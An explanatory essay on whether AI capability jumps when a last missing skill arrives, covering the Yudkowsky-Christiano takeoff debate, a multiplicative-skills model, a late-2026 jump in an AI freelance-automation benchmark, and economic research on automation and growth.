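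*Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes a missing gear from a secret ingredient. The last gear can be a small, ordinary part that happens to be the only one absent; it need not be a great discovery. The page quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2%.

In 2021 Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano in a long online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His main objection was to the inference that a system with almost all the parts has almost all the effect. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights does not necessarily have 95% of the ability. He asked which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has a tenth of its market value. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each split atom splits 0.999 others on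 average, but grows until something stops it if the average is 1.001.

He also sketched how a last gear might work in a mind. In his example, chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and adding the ability to reflect on one's own thinking produces a human. A developer who completed such a set of abilities could then run the system on 100 times as much hardware.

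AI Impacts describes a version that applies more directly to jobs, called "uneven skills". To replace a person, a system needs a minimum level of every skill the job requires. By the time its weakest skill reaches that minimum, its other skills may far exceed theirs. For example, by the time a driverless car is safe everywhere, it may be much better than any person at noticing bicycles. By the same reasoning, the first agent able to do a remote job alone would differ from an average new employee. It might reason as well as the best mathematicians, but employers could not have used most of that ability until the agent gained the skills it lacked.

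This argument became more persuasive in 2026, when models proved important theorems but still delivered work that clients would reject. Yudkowsky noted that evolution cannot literally have been missing a gear, because every ancestor had to function without it. AI developers don't face this constraint and can build an agent that reasons very well but cannot see what is wrong with its own drawing, so the missing-gear metaphor may fit AI better than the biology that inspired it.

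AI Impacts reviewed these arguments and found the replies stronger. It noted that new kinds of machine replace old ones all the time, yet it had verified only around five cases in which one advance brought more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. People can also fill a machine's gaps before it is complete. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so they did not have to wait for driverless cars to benefit from better navigation. But people cannot use some of a machine's strengths this way. A driver cannot use the instant reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

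A related reply is that higher spending can offset much of the gain from crossing a threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the value a buyer got for each dollar would rise much less. Yudkowsky doubted that such reasoning about markets would hold for AI. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep partly capable systems from having much economic effect, and he thought self-improving AI would eventually outpace both. The claim about self-improving AI goes well beyond complementary skills, and the freelance projects do not test it.

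### When the last skill releases the rest

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many skills each piece of work needs. Suppose there are 100 projects and five skills, all of them too weak at first. Suppose also that the projects are spread evenly over every possible combination of required skills, and that developers repair one skill at a time. The table shows how many projects the agent can then complete:

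| Skills each project requires | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Two | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Christiano's picture resembles the top row and Yudkowsky's the bottom one. In the rows between them, progress starts late and then accelerates. If each project requires three skills, the agent can complete 60 of the 100 projects only after the last repair, although it was already doing useful work before then.

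Progress is more gradual when one skill can substitute for another. A search tool can replace recall, and the rule that made Anthropic's shopkeeping agent look up every cost partly replaced memory. But no amount of reasoning could replace opening an unread settings file. A human colleague is the most flexible substitute and can fill almost any gap in an assistant's skills. AI can therefore become steadily more useful while its ability to work alone stays low and then rises sharply. The automation rate measures work done without a colleague's help, so it should change more abruptly than revenue or hours saved.

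It also matters whether skills improve together. If all five rise from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the same pace, the O-ring product goes from 0.08 to 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59, a steep rise with no sudden jump. If four are already at 0.9 and the fifth is stuck at 0.3, the product is 0.20, and it triples when the fifth catches up. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects AI's abilities to remain extremely uneven, which would leave room for such jumps. Christiano's own view also allows for them. He said in the 2021 debate that progress comes more easily where people have spent little money so far, so a neglected skill could improve very quickly once developers turned to it.

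### The doubling in autumn 2026

Between September and November, the automation rate rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, or from about 43 to about 99 of the 240 freelance projects.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how long earlier progress would have taken to produce the same gain. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the best score rose by an average of 1.4 points a month, and at that pace the latest gain would have taken almost 17 months. But the best score had also been doubling about every four months, and on that trend the gain would have taken less than five months. The gain came more than a year ahead of the linear trend and less than three months ahead of the exponential one. Both leads are far short of the ten-year standard, though the index is too new for that standard to mean much. Part of the earlier rise also came from a better setup rather than better models.

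Under Kremer's formula, a single skill could account for the 2.3-fold increase in the rate only if it was at 0.43 or below in September, because no skill can rise above 1. If five skills improved equally, each needed to go only from 0.71 to 0.84. This calculation treats all projects as alike, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows how a doubling can come from one large improvement or several modest ones.

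Anthropic published scores on other tests for the same models, which help to judge the possible single repairs. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Freelance projects | Reading charts | Simulated robotics | Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | Office work (AA-Briefcase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 44.8 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 71.0 | 29.8 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 64.4 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 61.2 |
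| Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 49.1 | 66.1 |

Chart reading improved greatly between the two Fable models, but that doesn't fully explain the rise in completed projects. GPT-6 Astra read charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 and completed half as many projects. It was also the weakest of the four at office work. Fable 5.2 led in every column, while each of the other three models came second in at least one. Three models with different weaknesses all completed about 20% of projects, and the one without an obvious weakness completed twice as many, as we would expect if the skills are complementary.

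The robotics scores, however, suggest that the jump could still have come from one missing skill. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the other three models on robotics, as it is on the freelance projects. None of those projects involves controlling a robot, but handling objects in space might draw on the same ability as 3D modeling, which many of them require. Four models are too few to settle the matter. A breakdown of the new successes by type of project would help, because a single spatial skill should have improved results in 3D work and architecture much more than in audio or data analysis.

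Quality had also been improving before the score reflected it. One project is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice. In July, the Center for AI Safety saw smoother motion and better timing with each newer model, but even Fable 5's version was not good enough to accept as finished work. If many projects were this close to acceptance, an ordinary improvement could have made dozens of them acceptable at once, so the number of accepted projects would have jumped even though the underlying skills improved gradually.

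The earlier rise, from 2.5% to 15.8%, illustrates another consequence of multiplication. If better models and better working conditions would each have multiplied the rate by 2.5, either one alone would have raised it to about 6%, and the two together to nearly 16%. In that case, the models' share of the gain has no single value, because much of the gain required both changes.

The record looks most like the middle rows of the table of repairs. Results stayed close to zero for a long time and then accelerated, which rules out a simple average of skills. But the increase came in several steps, and some projects succeeded at every stage, which would not happen if every project depended on the same final skill. About 141 projects still failed even after the doubling, so if a single missing skill would let the rest succeed, Fable 5.2 does not have it.

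### From single tasks to firms and economies

A firm can also adopt AI abruptly even when the AI improves gradually. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's formula to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the next, and firms may have to automate several tasks together or none.

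For example, a firm might sell a product that would be worth $100 if two tasks were done perfectly. People do each task at a quality of 0.6, so the product sells for $36 (0.6 × 0.6 × $100). Software does either task at 0.9 but costs $20 more per task than the labor it saves. Automating one task raises the product's value to $54, a gain of $18, which is less than the $20 cost. Automating both raises it to $81, a gain of $45 for a cost of $40. As the software gradually improves, the firm automates neither task until quality reaches about 0.87, and then automates both at once.

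Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because better machines raise the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. In the earlier example with five skills, a person who raises one weak skill from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.06 when three others are also weak, but 0.21 when it is the only weak one left. Because the remaining tasks become more valuable, they argue, forecasts that add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces. The income gains last only as long as some bottleneck task still needs a person.

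Jones and Tonetti estimate that, across the economy as a whole, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automation is therefore to move work from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarizes their estimate that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

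Weak links limit what any one of these machines can add. Software makes up about 2% of US output. With σ = 0.5, an infinite supply of it would raise total output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

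Forecasts differ on how soon that will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Its fastest scenario has annual growth reaching 13% by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he or she thinks automation will arrive earlier than Jones allows for. Weak links slow growth only until machines take them over, so much depends on how quickly that happens. The freelance projects suggest that it can happen within months in digital work, but they don't cover construction, clinical trials or manufacturing.
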